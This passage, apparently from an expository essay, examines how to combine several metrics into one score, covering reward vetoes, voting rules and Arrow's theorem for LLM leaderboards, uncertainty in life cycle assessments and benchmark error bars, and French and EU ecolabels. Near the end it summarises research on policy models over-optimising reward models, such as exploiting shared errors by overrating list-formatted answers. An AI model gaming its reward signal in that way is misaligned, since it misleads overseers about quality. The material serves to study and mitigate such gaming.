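The penalty for additions had a gate, a rule that switches a reward on or off. The penalty applied only when an AI classifier judged that the user wanted the request followed strictly. Other users may welcome additions, such as flowers beside an Impressionist country road. On 400 test prompts, the classifier and human labellers agreed 89.5% of the time about whether a request was strict. The GDPO experiments on mathematics used another kind of gate, which gave a length reward only for correct answers.

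After the first round of training, the team found that the model sometimes added garbled text, or produced something like a photograph when the user had asked for an illustration. They built detectors for both faults and gave them a veto over the preference reward $z$:

$$\bar{z} = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. When $v$ is 1, a preference reward of 1.5 becomes 0, but a reward of −0.5 stays the same. This rule is weaker than the caregiver's veto because a faulty image can still earn the other two rewards.

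The table shows how often a judge model preferred each trained model's images to those of the original model, FLUX.2-dev:

| Reward design | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Penalty for additions on every prompt, no detectors | 60.5% |
| Penalty for additions on strict prompts only, no detectors | 64.2% |
| The same, with an added reward for passing the detectors | 52.6% |
| The same, with a veto on every prompt | 55.9% |
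| The same, with a veto only where the fault matters | 63.5% |

The veto worked much better than the added reward. Ban and colleagues designed it so that the model could not gain merely by learning to satisfy the detectors. But it did not improve on the version with no detectors. Its narrower benefit was that clean text accounted for 9% of the veto model's wins, compared with 3% without the veto. Averaging the parameters of these two models raised the win rate to 66.0%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be chance.

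### What a veto hides

In the first example, raising the safety threshold from 66 to 67 rejects B and leaves only C. The evaluator gives up 40 points of capability for one point on the threshold, a trade few people would make explicitly. The result may also depend on luck. If B's safety score of 66 is a percentage from a test with 100 questions, its standard error is about 5 points, so B could easily pass one time and fail the next.

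Below the threshold, a veto gives no credit for improvement. A system with a safety score of 40 gets the same rejection as one with 10. This may be acceptable for a release decision, because the developers can still see from the safety results how far the system fell short. It is a bigger problem in training. If all ten of the caregiver's conversations about a scenario contain a violation, they all get −16, and the model learns nothing about which one was least harmful.

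A penalty that grows with the shortfall avoids the jump:

$$S = c - \lambda \max(0,\; t - s)$$

Here $t$ is the safety threshold, and $\lambda$ is the number of capability points lost for each point below it. Like the rule of Peng and colleagues, this gives no extra credit for safety beyond the limit. With $t = 67$ and $\lambda = 2$, A scores 44, B scores 68 and C scores 30, so B is no longer rejected for missing the threshold by one point. But the designer has to set an explicit exchange rate between safety and capability, and get it right. With $\lambda = 1$, A scores 71 and B scores 69, so A, the capable but unsafe system, wins again.

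## Can voting rules replace weights?

Weighted sums, thresholds and penalties all require someone to decide how much one metric is worth relative to another. Voting rules seem to avoid that decision. Each metric gives a ranking of the models from best to worst, and the voting rule combines these rankings as if they were ballots. Only the order on each metric counts, so nobody has to decide how many points of accuracy a second of delay is worth.

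### Three models and three votes

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, applied this idea to HELM MMLU, which tests language models on questions in 57 subjects and also records the speed and length of their answers. These are the results on human aging for GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4, from June and November 2023:

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
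| June GPT-4 | 83.4% | 0.406 seconds | 1.000 bytes |
| November GPT-4 | 85.7% | 0.472 seconds | 1.027 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 seconds | 1.013 bytes |

Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and ranks the one that does better on more metrics above the other. June GPT-4 beats November GPT-4 on time and length, and beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and length. GPT-3.5 beats November GPT-4 on time and length. The ranking is therefore June GPT-4, GPT-3.5, November GPT-4.

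The Borda count gives points for position. With $n$ models, first place on a metric earns $n-1$ points, second place $n-2$, and last place none. June GPT-4 gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, GPT-3.5 gets 3 and November GPT-4 gets 2. The mean win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins. With $k$ metrics and no ties, it is

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{Borda points}}{k(n-1)}$$

so it always gives the same order as the Borda count. Here the win rates are 67%, 50% and 33%. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that convert text into numbers, uses the Borda count, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*.

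All three rules agree in this example, but the result is hard to defend. GPT-3.5 ranks above November GPT-4, which is 9.4 percentage points more accurate, because it answers a tenth of a second sooner and saves about one byte in every 74 answers. The rules count each of those tiny leads as much as the large lead in accuracy.

### When majorities form a cycle

On formal logic, another of the 57 subjects, the majorities contradict each other:

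| Metric | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Answer length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Whichever model the evaluator puts first, another beats it on most of the metrics. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The Borda count doesn't pick a winner either, since each model gets 3 points.

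Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every set of three metrics from a list of six, and every set of three models, so a single cycle was enough for a subject to count. In a separate test with 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, however, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of nearly 200,000 cases. Consistent rankings were less common in larger comparisons, at 80% with nine models and three metrics.

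A cycle among lower-ranked models may not matter to someone who needs only one winner. Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking first for a model that beats every other model. If there isn't one, the evaluator can take the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tests, using accuracy and two measures of computing time. Majority voting ranked all the models consistently on 40 datasets, produced a clear winner on another 21, and produced a shortlist on 18 of the remaining 19.

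### How a weak model can change the winner

The Borda count always produces a ranking, though possibly with ties, but the order of two models can depend on whether a third is included. Suppose three metrics rank the models A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. If only A and B are compared, A wins by 3 points to 2. With C included, B has 7 points, A has 6 and C has 2. B now wins, although C is worse than B on every metric. The company that makes B could take first place by releasing a weaker version of its model.

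Gordienko and colleagues looked for such reversals on HELM MMLU. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by average position on accuracy, time and length, which is equivalent to the Borda count, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, the addition could reverse the order of at least two of the original models. On world history, adding Llama-2, the least accurate of the 16, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on time and left GPT-3.5 where it was.

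*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) had already measured this instability. It proposed eight voting rules as alternatives to the average score and used several of them to re-rank existing leaderboards. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the same system stayed first under every rule compared, but the human baseline rose by as many as 13 places. People scored highest on several tasks, and a rule that counts only first places ranked them second.

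They then built up the GLUE table by adding systems one at a time in random order, and counted how often a new system changed the order of the first two. The Borda count averaged about 8 changes per run, and the plain average produced none. The Copeland rule, which ranks systems by how many others they beat in majority votes minus how many beat them, averaged 2.8. Although a majority vote between two systems ignores all others, counting victories makes the ranking depend on which other systems are in the table.

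Outranking in LCA has the same weakness, as the PROMETHEE example in the previous section showed. If PROMETHEE counted every difference as a full win, it would produce the same ranking as a weighted Borda count.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In the early 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that these faults are not specific to particular voting rules. The theorem concerns five conditions. For each one, the table gives a rule that breaks it but meets the other four:

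| Condition | Meaning for a benchmark | Rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any combination of rankings | Majority voting that accepts only certain patterns of rankings |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Pairwise majority |
| Weak Pareto | If every metric prefers A to B, so does the result | Alphabetical order |
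| Non-dictatorship | No single metric always gets its way | Ranking by accuracy alone |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how each metric ranks those two | Borda count |

With two or more metrics and at least three models, no rule meets all five conditions. Arrow kept the set of options fixed. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) restates his theorem for leaderboards, where independence means in practice that adding a model should not reorder the others.

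The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow left out the strength of people's preferences because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Benchmarks provide magnitudes as well as ranks. A weighted average on a fixed scale meets close equivalents of all five conditions, because it always produces a ranking, places model A above model B when every metric does, gives no metric total control as long as the others can outweigh it, and compares A with B independently of model C. Min-max rescaling fails the last of these, because its scale depends on which models are in the table.

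Arrow's doubt still matters because averaging accuracy with time requires deciding how many seconds a point of accuracy is worth. Zhang and Hardt warn that if the scales differ enough, one task can dominate the average, much like a dictator. Arrow's theorem shows that rankings contain too little information for a rule to meet all five conditions, but it doesn't show that combining benchmarks is impossible.

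Independence is also the condition most open to question. When C ranks between B and A on two metrics, that hints that A trails B by a wide margin, and the Borda count uses that hint. But the number of models ranked between two others is a poor measure of the distance between them, especially if companies can add models as they like.

### Rankings with a single peak

One way around the theorem is to give up unrestricted domain. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if one can place the options along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Voters choosing a tax rate might have such preferences.

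The human-aging results fit the pattern if the models are placed in the order November GPT-4, June GPT-4, GPT-3.5. November GPT-4 is best on accuracy, followed by June GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. The order is reversed on time, and June GPT-4 is best on length. June GPT-4 is therefore the middle peak, and it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics, as Black's result predicts.

With three models, the rankings are single-peaked if at least one model is never last, because that model can be placed in the middle of the line. June GPT-4 is never last on human aging. On formal logic, each model is last on one metric, so no order along a line makes the rankings single-peaked.

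Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 settings, each combining a set of models with a set of metrics. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. That count fell to 1,342 when they broke ties in reverse alphabetical order. Of the 1,426 settings, 451 had an even number of metrics, so Black's guarantee did not apply to them.

These figures overstate how useful the condition is, because four of the six metrics in this test were versions of accuracy that differed only in how strictly they matched the answer. The condition held throughout in 411 of the 415 settings that used only these accuracy metrics, but in only a third of those that included time or length. For sets with one accuracy metric plus time and length, 39.8% of the individual rankings were single-peaked, compared with 46.1% for random rankings of the same sizes. None of the 80 OpenML datasets met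 the condition.

The guarantee is therefore most often available when the metrics nearly agree, and in that case almost any rule would give much the same ranking. It is often missing when accuracy conflicts with speed, which is when an evaluator most needs help. Majority voting still gave a consistent ranking in 80.8% of those cases, so checking directly for cycles is more informative than checking for single peaks.

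### Do diverse benchmarks have to be unstable?

Zhang and Hardt measured how much model rankings differ between the tasks in a benchmark, and how far small changes can move the overall ranking. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates, those with more varied task rankings were generally less stable. This trade-off is an empirical finding, unlike their version of Arrow's theorem, which they proved.

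For the benchmarks that average scores, the change consisted of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the answers in task $j$ stays intact, model $i$'s expected score on that task becomes

$$\alpha_j s_{ij} + (1-\alpha_j)\,p_j$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the original score and $p_j$ is the score expected on the random answers. The second term is the same for every model, so it can't affect the ranking. The first term multiplies every gap between models by $\alpha_j$. Zhang and Hardt call the change irrelevant because it preserves the order within each task, but in the average it works exactly like a lower weight.

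They searched for the most disruptive combination and allowed $\alpha_j$ to fall to 1% or less, which is an extreme change in weights. A milder test, in which every task kept at least half its answers, is more worrying. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks ranked models very differently, at least one model still moved by about 45 places out of 100.

For the win-rate benchmarks, the test ranked the top fifth of the models alone and then added whichever weaker models changed the order most. In more than half of the benchmarks, a model moved by at least half the length of the top-fifth ranking. That could be as little as two places in seven of the eleven benchmarks, which had only 26 models each and so about five in the top fifth.

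Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because when tasks disagree, the ranking has to depend on how the evaluator settles the disagreement. If all tasks agree, as a hundred copies of one test would, no change of weights can alter the ranking. An evaluator who valued stability above everything else would therefore end up measuring only one thing.

### The weights are still there

Giving each metric one vote weights them all equally, so similar metrics gain extra influence here too. When Gordienko and colleagues combined two accuracy metrics with one efficiency metric, majority voting was consistent in 99.94% of cases, probably because the two accuracy metrics usually outvoted the efficiency metric.

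Voting rules can also include explicit weights. Gordienko and colleagues suggest repeating a metric's ranking to give it more votes, and Rofin and colleagues let evaluators divide one vote among all the tasks in a group. But majority voting responds coarsely to weights. With three metrics, the result is the same as long as every weight is below one half. On human aging, June GPT-4 would win whether accuracy had 34% or 49% of the vote. At 51%, accuracy alone would decide the whole ranking. The Borda count responds more gradually. If time and length share the remaining weight equally, November GPT-4 wins only when accuracy has more than 60%.

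Ignoring the size of differences can make cheating harder. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data for it to rank first. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult tasks, the median across 4,507 models was 22 tasks when models were ranked by mean win rate and 13 when they were ranked by plain average. The likely explanation is that a model trained on the answers can score far above every honest rival. In an average, this large lead can make up for weak results on other tasks, but in a win rate it counts no more than a narrow one.

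Voting rules in general don't share this advantage of the win rate. Under pairwise majority the median was only 12 tasks, because a model that beats each rival on half the tasks at least ties. The calculation also keeps the list of models fixed, so it doesn't cover a developer who raises a model's win rate by entering weaker ones.

### Which metrics get a vote?

Running every available test is expensive, so evaluators often choose a smaller set. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes two standards for making that set representative. The first prevents under-representation. Suppose the designer chooses a group size of 10. If 23 of 100 metrics rank a model first, at least two of the chosen metrics must do so too, one for each full group of 10. The same rule applies to the top two, the top three and so on.

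The second standard also prevents over-representation. For every model and every cut-off $r$, the share of metrics that place the model in the top $r$ may differ between the full and the chosen set by at most $\varepsilon$. If the Borda count is scaled to run from 0 to 1, each model's average score then changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so two models that were more than $2\varepsilon$ apart keep their order. A set of

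$$\frac{\ln(2m)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

metrics is always large enough for $m$ models. For 120 models and an error of 0.1, that is about 550 metrics, far more than most benchmarks have. Real rankings are easier to represent than the worst case. On BIG-bench, with 141 metrics and 120 models, Procaccia and colleagues found sets smaller than the official 24-metric version that met both standards more closely. They got similar results for HELM and for a set of hospital safety measures.

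They warn that the chosen metrics may not suit new models, and that any bias in the full collection, such as too many tests of one kind, carries over to the smaller collection.

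## How should uncertainty enter a combined score?

A T-shirt's water use is an estimate, and a model that scores 86% on a benchmark might score 84% on a fresh set of similar questions. Averages, vetoes and votes all ignore this uncertainty and treat each result as exact. An evaluator can report the uncertainty beside the combined score or account for it within the score by giving unreliable metrics less weight. The EU's LCA method takes the second approach in the final adjustment to its panel weights.

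### Data, models and values

*Methodological review and detailed guidance for the life cycle interpretation phase* (Laurent, Weidema and colleagues, 2020) separates uncertainty about parameters, models and choices. For the T-shirt, the amount of electricity the dye works used is an uncertain parameter. The model that predicts how many species a degree of warming will eliminate is also uncertain. How much a lost species matters compared with a lost year of health is a choice.

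Better measurement reduces the first kind of doubt and better science reduces the second, but neither settles the choice. Probabilities therefore suit data best. Heijungs and Kleijn (2001), in *Numerical Approaches Towards Life Cycle Interpretation*, also allow them for methods, though they note that such probabilities are degrees of belief. For example, an analyst might give one way of dividing a factory's emissions among its products a probability of 40%, and two others 30% each. A result averaged over all three methods may match none of them, so it is clearer to calculate the ranking separately under each. Analysts can also sample weights at random, as the solar study did. This shows how much the ranking depends on values, but it doesn't measure how likely the ranking is to be right.

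### When errors add up and when they cancel

Write $z_i$ for the normalised result on metric $i$ and $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of its error. The variance of the weighted sum is

$$\text{Var}(S) = \sum_i w_i^2 \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j \,\text{Cov}(z_i, z_j)$$

Averaging metrics reduces error less when their errors are positively correlated, which is easy to forget. Suppose two metrics each have a weight of one half and an error of 4 points. The combined score has an error of 2.8 points if the errors are independent and 3.5 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the errors always move together, it stays at 4 points.

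In a comparison, shared errors help:

$$\text{Var}(S_A - S_B) = \text{Var}(S_A) + \text{Var}(S_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(S_A, S_B)$$

Suppose product A takes 10 kWh of electricity to make and B takes 9 kWh from the same grid. Each kWh causes 0.5 kg of CO2 equivalent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg, and each product has a separate error of 0.1 kg. The estimates are 5.0 kg for A and 4.5 kg for B.

| | Grid error treated as separate | Grid error treated as shared |
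|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference | 1.35 kg | 0.17 kg |
| Chance that B is better, with normal errors | 64% | 99.8% |

If the grid is dirtier than the analyst thinks, it is dirtier for both products. Hertwich made this point at Brighton about comparing ranges of harm.

### From quality grades to a thousand runs

Real LCAs have thousands of inputs, so analysts usually propagate the errors by Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a value for every input from its probability distribution, calculates the results, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times.

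Few of those distributions come from repeated measurements. ecoinvent's *Uncertainties* explains how the widely used database constructs them. Each amount starts with a basic variance for its type, because even good data fluctuate. The data provider then grades the figure from 1 (best) to 5 on reliability, completeness, age, geography and technology, and each grade adds some variance:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{basic}}^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \sigma_k^2$$

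The distribution is usually lognormal: the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve, so the amount never falls below zero. Suppose a figure of 10 kg has a basic variance of 0.01, and a poor reliability grade adds 0.04. Then the standard deviation of the logarithm, $\sigma$, is 0.22, and about 95% of draws lie within a factor of $e^{2\sigma} = 1.56$ of 10 kg, or between 6.4 and 15.6 kg.

The conversion from grades to variances began as expert judgement. The original factors never exceeded 2 and were mostly below 1.5 (Ciroth, 2012, *Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent*). To find evidence for the factors, Ciroth, Muller and colleagues later sorted existing data by grade and compared the spread in each group with the spread in the best-graded group (2013, *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent*). They derived factors for almost every grade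 but expected them to change with more data. A range simulated from such factors can therefore look more like a measurement than it is.

### Catfish and cars

*Product Carbon Footprints and Their Uncertainties in Comparative Decision Contexts* (Henriksson, Heijungs and colleagues, 2015) compared Vietnamese catfish from 36 small family farms and 36 large corporate ones. Both kinds of farm relied on many of the same supply chains, so in each of 1,000 runs the researchers used the same draws for both, except for pond emissions, which they drew separately. Each footprint had a wide range, but the difference was clear, with a tonne of fish from the family farms causing a median of 824 kg more CO2 equivalent.

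Comparing figures from separate studies would lose this advantage. Henriksson and colleagues note that footprints of identical products can differ tenfold between studies, even when the studies follow the same guidelines.

Mendoza Beltran, Prado and colleagues (2018), in *Quantified Uncertainties in Comparative Life Cycle Assessment*, applied the same approach to three cars, each driven 150,000 km. One had a battery, one a hydrogen fuel cell and one a combustion engine. They used 1,000 runs with shared draws and ten impact categories. These three comparisons gave very different pictures:

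| Impact | Comparison | Overlap of the two distributions | Runs in which the first car did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionising radiation | Hydrogen against combustion | 79% | 100% |
| Summer smog | Hydrogen against battery | 63% | 83% |
| Acidification | Battery against combustion | 88% | 54% |

Single estimates put the battery car ahead of the combustion car on acidification, but the battery car did better in barely more than half of the simulation runs. On radiation, the distributions overlap heavily, yet the hydrogen car did better in every run because both cars' results rose and fell together.

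The radiation result gives reason to be cautious about a method that Prado (2015) had used on the five solar technologies in *Stochastic Multi Attribute Analysis for Comparative Life Cycle Assessment*. Prado treated a small overlap as a sign that a difference mattered to the choice. Overlap accounts for the size of a difference but ignores which results came from the same run. Counting wins has the opposite fault, because a win by one gram counts as much as a win by a tonne.

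A standard significance test did no better, finding a significant difference in all 30 comparisons, including the near tie on acidification. An analyst can make almost any simulated difference significant by running more simulations, so Mendoza Beltran and colleagues recommend a test that also requires a minimum difference, such as 0.2 standard deviations. For the same reason, a buyer learns more from the 824 kg gap between the catfish farms than from its tiny p-value.

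Even when an option wins 100% of runs, that result depends on the model. The car study varied only the inventory data and used one impact method throughout. In the solar study, changing the impact method moved amorphous silicon from last place to first, and more runs with a single method would not have revealed this.

### How data quality got into the EU weights

Monte Carlo simulation leaves the weights alone. Sala and colleagues changed them. They graded each impact category on how completely the normalisation data covered the world's emissions, how good those data were, and how sound the impact model was. They turned the grades into numbers and averaged the three to get a robustness factor $\rho_i$, a multiplier that lowers the weight of an unreliable metric. The final weight is

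$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_k w_k\,\rho_k}$$

They considered two scales for the grades. The milder one gave 1 for grade I, 0.8 for II, 0.6 for III and 0.5 for a model still rated as interim. The harsher one gave 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Climate change, graded II once and I twice, got a factor of 0.93 on the milder scale and 0.87 on the harsher one. Each toxicity category got 0.57 on the milder scale and 0.17 on the harsher one.

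Sala and colleagues published factors for both scales but final weights only for the harsher one. Putting the milder factors into the same formula gives the middle column:

| Impact | Before adjustment | Milder scale | Harsher scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 12.9% | 15.8% | 21.1% |
| Toxicity, three categories together | 18.8% | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| Particulate matter | 5.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
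| Water use | 9.7% | 9.3% | 8.5% |

The report is inconsistent about which scale to use. One chapter recommends the milder scale, to avoid overlooking poorly measured impacts, and warns that the harsher one may conflict with the precautionary principle. But the final table in the next chapter uses the harsher scale.

According to an annex on the consultation, the draft used the milder scale, several commenters asked for the harsher one, and the JRC agreed to discount uncertain impacts more strongly. The recommendation of the milder scale is probably left over from the draft.

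Eighteen people had commented, five of them from one company. All but two of those who addressed robustness wanted it included in the weights, so that an uncertain impact would be less likely to dominate the score. One of those two wanted to keep robustness and weighting separate. The JRC rejected another proposal, to drop the least reliable categories, because the method was supposed to be comprehensive. It answered a complaint that the grading was obscure by saying that the grading was ultimately "based on expert judgment".

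The exchange rates change more than the percentages suggest. Before the adjustment, a person-year of climate impact counted as much as 2.1 person-years of freshwater ecotoxicity. The figure would be 3.5 on the milder scale and is 11 on the harsher one. Without the factors, the T-shirt's ecotoxicity would score almost three quarters as much as its climate impact, instead of a seventh.

The panels had given toxicity nearly a fifth of the total weight, but someone who sees only the final weights cannot tell whether people cared little about toxicity or the data were poor. The Commission consulted again in 2025 on the robustness factors behind those weights.

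### When unreliable metrics deserve less weight

Discounting by reliability is correct when several metrics are noisy readings of the same quantity. Suppose the readings are right on average, their errors are independent, and the weights must add up to 1. The best weights minimise $\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2$. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one reading to another must not change the variance, so $2w_i\sigma_i^2$ has to be the same for every reading. That gives

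$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}$$

which statisticians call inverse-variance weighting. If one thermometer has an error of 1 degree and another an error of 3, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted average then has an error of 0.95 degrees, compared with 1.58 for a plain average.

Climate change and toxicity are different harms, however, so a good measurement of one cannot stand in for the other. In this invented example, the harms are in the same units, lower is better, and the last two columns multiply each harm by its robustness factor:

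| Product | Climate harm | Toxic harm, best estimate | Total | Milder factors | Harsher factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15.0 | **10.3** |
| B | 12 | 2 | **14** | **12.3** | 10.7 |

On the best estimates, B does much less harm. A would be the better choice only if the toxicity model overstated both products' toxicity more than fourfold. The harsher factors still rank A first, because they count toxic harm at a sixth of its estimated value. Someone who wants to minimise expected harm should count an unbiased estimate in full, however uncertain it is. A cautious person might even add a margin for bad surprises. The JRC asked whether less robust impacts should weigh more, and everyone who answered preferred to give them less weight.

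There is a better argument for the discount than the one about reliability in general. If measured differences between products are mostly noise, a large one probably overstates the real difference. Suppose real differences have variance $\tau^2$ around zero, measurement errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and both follow bell curves. The best estimate of the real difference is then

$$\hat d = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\, d$$

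where $d$ is the measured difference. A factor of 0.17 is right if the noise has about five times the variance of the real differences. That might be true of toxicity, since the JRC said that unresolved problems kept the toxicity results from distinguishing products in a meaningful way.

But the JRC did not estimate either variance. A single factor cannot suit every comparison, because errors cancel far more when two similar shirts are compared than when a shirt is compared with a television. Two of the three grades also describe the normalisation data, and an error there multiplies every product's toxicity score by the same amount. If missing data make the reference a hundred times too small, a factor of 0.17 still leaves the scores 17 times too high, but the same factor removes most of a real harm from the total if the reference is about right.

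### Error bars on benchmark scores

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its designers could have asked. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a score of 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points.

Questions often come in clusters, though, such as ten questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong, so ten questions provide less information than ten separate ones would. With $m$ questions per cluster and a correlation of $c$ between scores in the same cluster,

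$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\,c}$$

If each passage has ten questions whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 1.3 to 3.0 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that clustered standard errors on some popular benchmarks were more than three times the simple ones.

A hard question tends to be hard for every model, so models' scores share some error. This makes comparisons between models more precise, as it did in the catfish comparison. Miller found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on individual questions. In the example without clusters, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the standard error of the difference between two such models from 1.8 points to 1.3. An evaluator can get this extra precision without collecting more data by comparing the models question by question.

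These errors carry over into an index in proportion to the weights. The physics test in the Artificial Analysis index has 40 questions and a weight of 10%. A score of 61% on it has a standard error of up to 7.7 points, or about 0.8 points on the index from this test alone.

Giving small tests little weight to remove this noise would be a mistake. Suppose an evaluator averages a 4,000-question general-knowledge quiz with 40 expert-written tests of whether a model helps with an attack. If single questions are equally noisy, inverse-variance weighting gives the attack tests 1% of the total. That would make sense if both measured one underlying ability, as Epoch AI assumes when its index gives noisy benchmarks less influence. For a decision about releasing the model, the evaluator should write more attack tests and report the wide margin of error in the meantime.

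### Reward models that disagree

In training, uncertainty about the reward matters most for unusual answers, since a reward model has seen few examples like them. One response is an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same answer. The designer can use the lowest of the scores, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda\, s^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean score, $s^2$ is the variance among the models, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In this invented example $\lambda$ is 0.5:

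| Answer | True quality | Four models' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 6 | 6.8 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Strange and wrong | 4 | 10, 9, 10, 3 | 8.0 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Neatly formatted and wrong | 4 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | **9.0** | **9** | **9.0** |

Both cautious rules put the strange answer below the correct one, where the plain mean had put it above. Their penalty for doubt works in the opposite direction to the EU's robustness factors, under which doubt about a product's toxicity counts in the product's favour.

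Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested both rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. When a system wrote many answers and kept the one with the highest reward, both rules almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved results by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, they prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. But because the gold model supplied the labels, the experiment did not include any bias that human raters share.

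The neatly formatted answer in the table shows why that matters. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with standard deviation $\sigma_c$ and an independent part with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. With $K$ models, the variance of the mean's error is

$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{K}$$

If the shared and independent errors each have a standard deviation of 2, the combined error is 2.8 for one model and 2.2 for the average of five, and averaging more models never brings it below 2. Disagreement between the models reveals only the independent part. In the catfish comparison, shared errors cancelled because they affected both options. Here every model makes the same error, but it raises the score only of answers with the favoured formatting, so averaging the models doesn't reduce those answers' undeserved advantage.

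*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) documents this failure. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, worked better than those whose members differed only in the final stage. Both kinds still let models exploit errors that all the members made, such as overrating answers written as lists. Adding more models of the same kind would not have exposed those errors, so a designer needs a check with different weaknesses, such as people who compare answers with the formatting removed.

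## What happened when products were given a single environmental score?

Arguments about weights have higher stakes once shoppers see the score, because a weighting decision can reduce a producer's sales. France and the EU have both worked on single scores for everyday products, but ISO 14044, the international standard for LCA, bans weighting in public comparisons of competing products.

### Why the standard bans weighted comparisons

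The ban also covers claims that a product is as good as a competing product. The reason, according to BBSQ's *FDBNS 14044:2006* (2025), a draft Bahamian standard that reproduces the ISO text, is that weighting steps "are based on value-choices and are not scientifically based", so people with different preferences can get different rankings from the same results.

A company that wants to make such a claim has to compare the products one impact at a time. If its shirt causes 20% less climate impact than a rival's but uses 20% more water, it can publish both figures, but not a weighted total that ranks its shirt higher. NIST, the US standards institute, therefore tells users of its product-comparison tool to switch weighting off if they plan to make an environmental claim. Even an unweighted LCA can't be the only basis for a claim of overall superiority.

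The ban stops a company from picking weights that make its own product look good. But a shopper who cares about both climate and water still has to weigh one against the other, with less information than the company has. A later ISO specification covers how to develop weights and generate single scores, but it recommends no particular set of weights.

The EU's 2021 method allows comparisons only under detailed rules for a product category, such as the clothing rules used for the T-shirt. Weidema and Schmidt (2024) object in *Proposals for improvements to the PEF method* that such categories are hard to define, because customers decide which products compete. For consumer goods, they would compare impact per euro spent, since someone who buys the cheaper product can spend the savings on other things that also do harm.

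Scoring products per euro instead of per item can reverse a ranking. Suppose a €10 shirt scores 2 points of harm and a €40 shirt scores 4. The expensive shirt does twice the harm but looks better per euro, at 0.1 points against 0.2. It is the better choice only if the buyer of the cheap shirt would spend the €30 saved on things that cause more than 2 points of harm.

### Organic beef on two French labels

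French laws of 2020 and 2021 called for an environmental label on food, and the government invited proposals. The French agricultural research institute INRAE (2025) lists two proposals that continued beyond the first phase. The shopping app Yuka and its partners proposed Eco-score, now also called Green-score. A group led by ITAB, an organic farming institute, proposed Planet-score.

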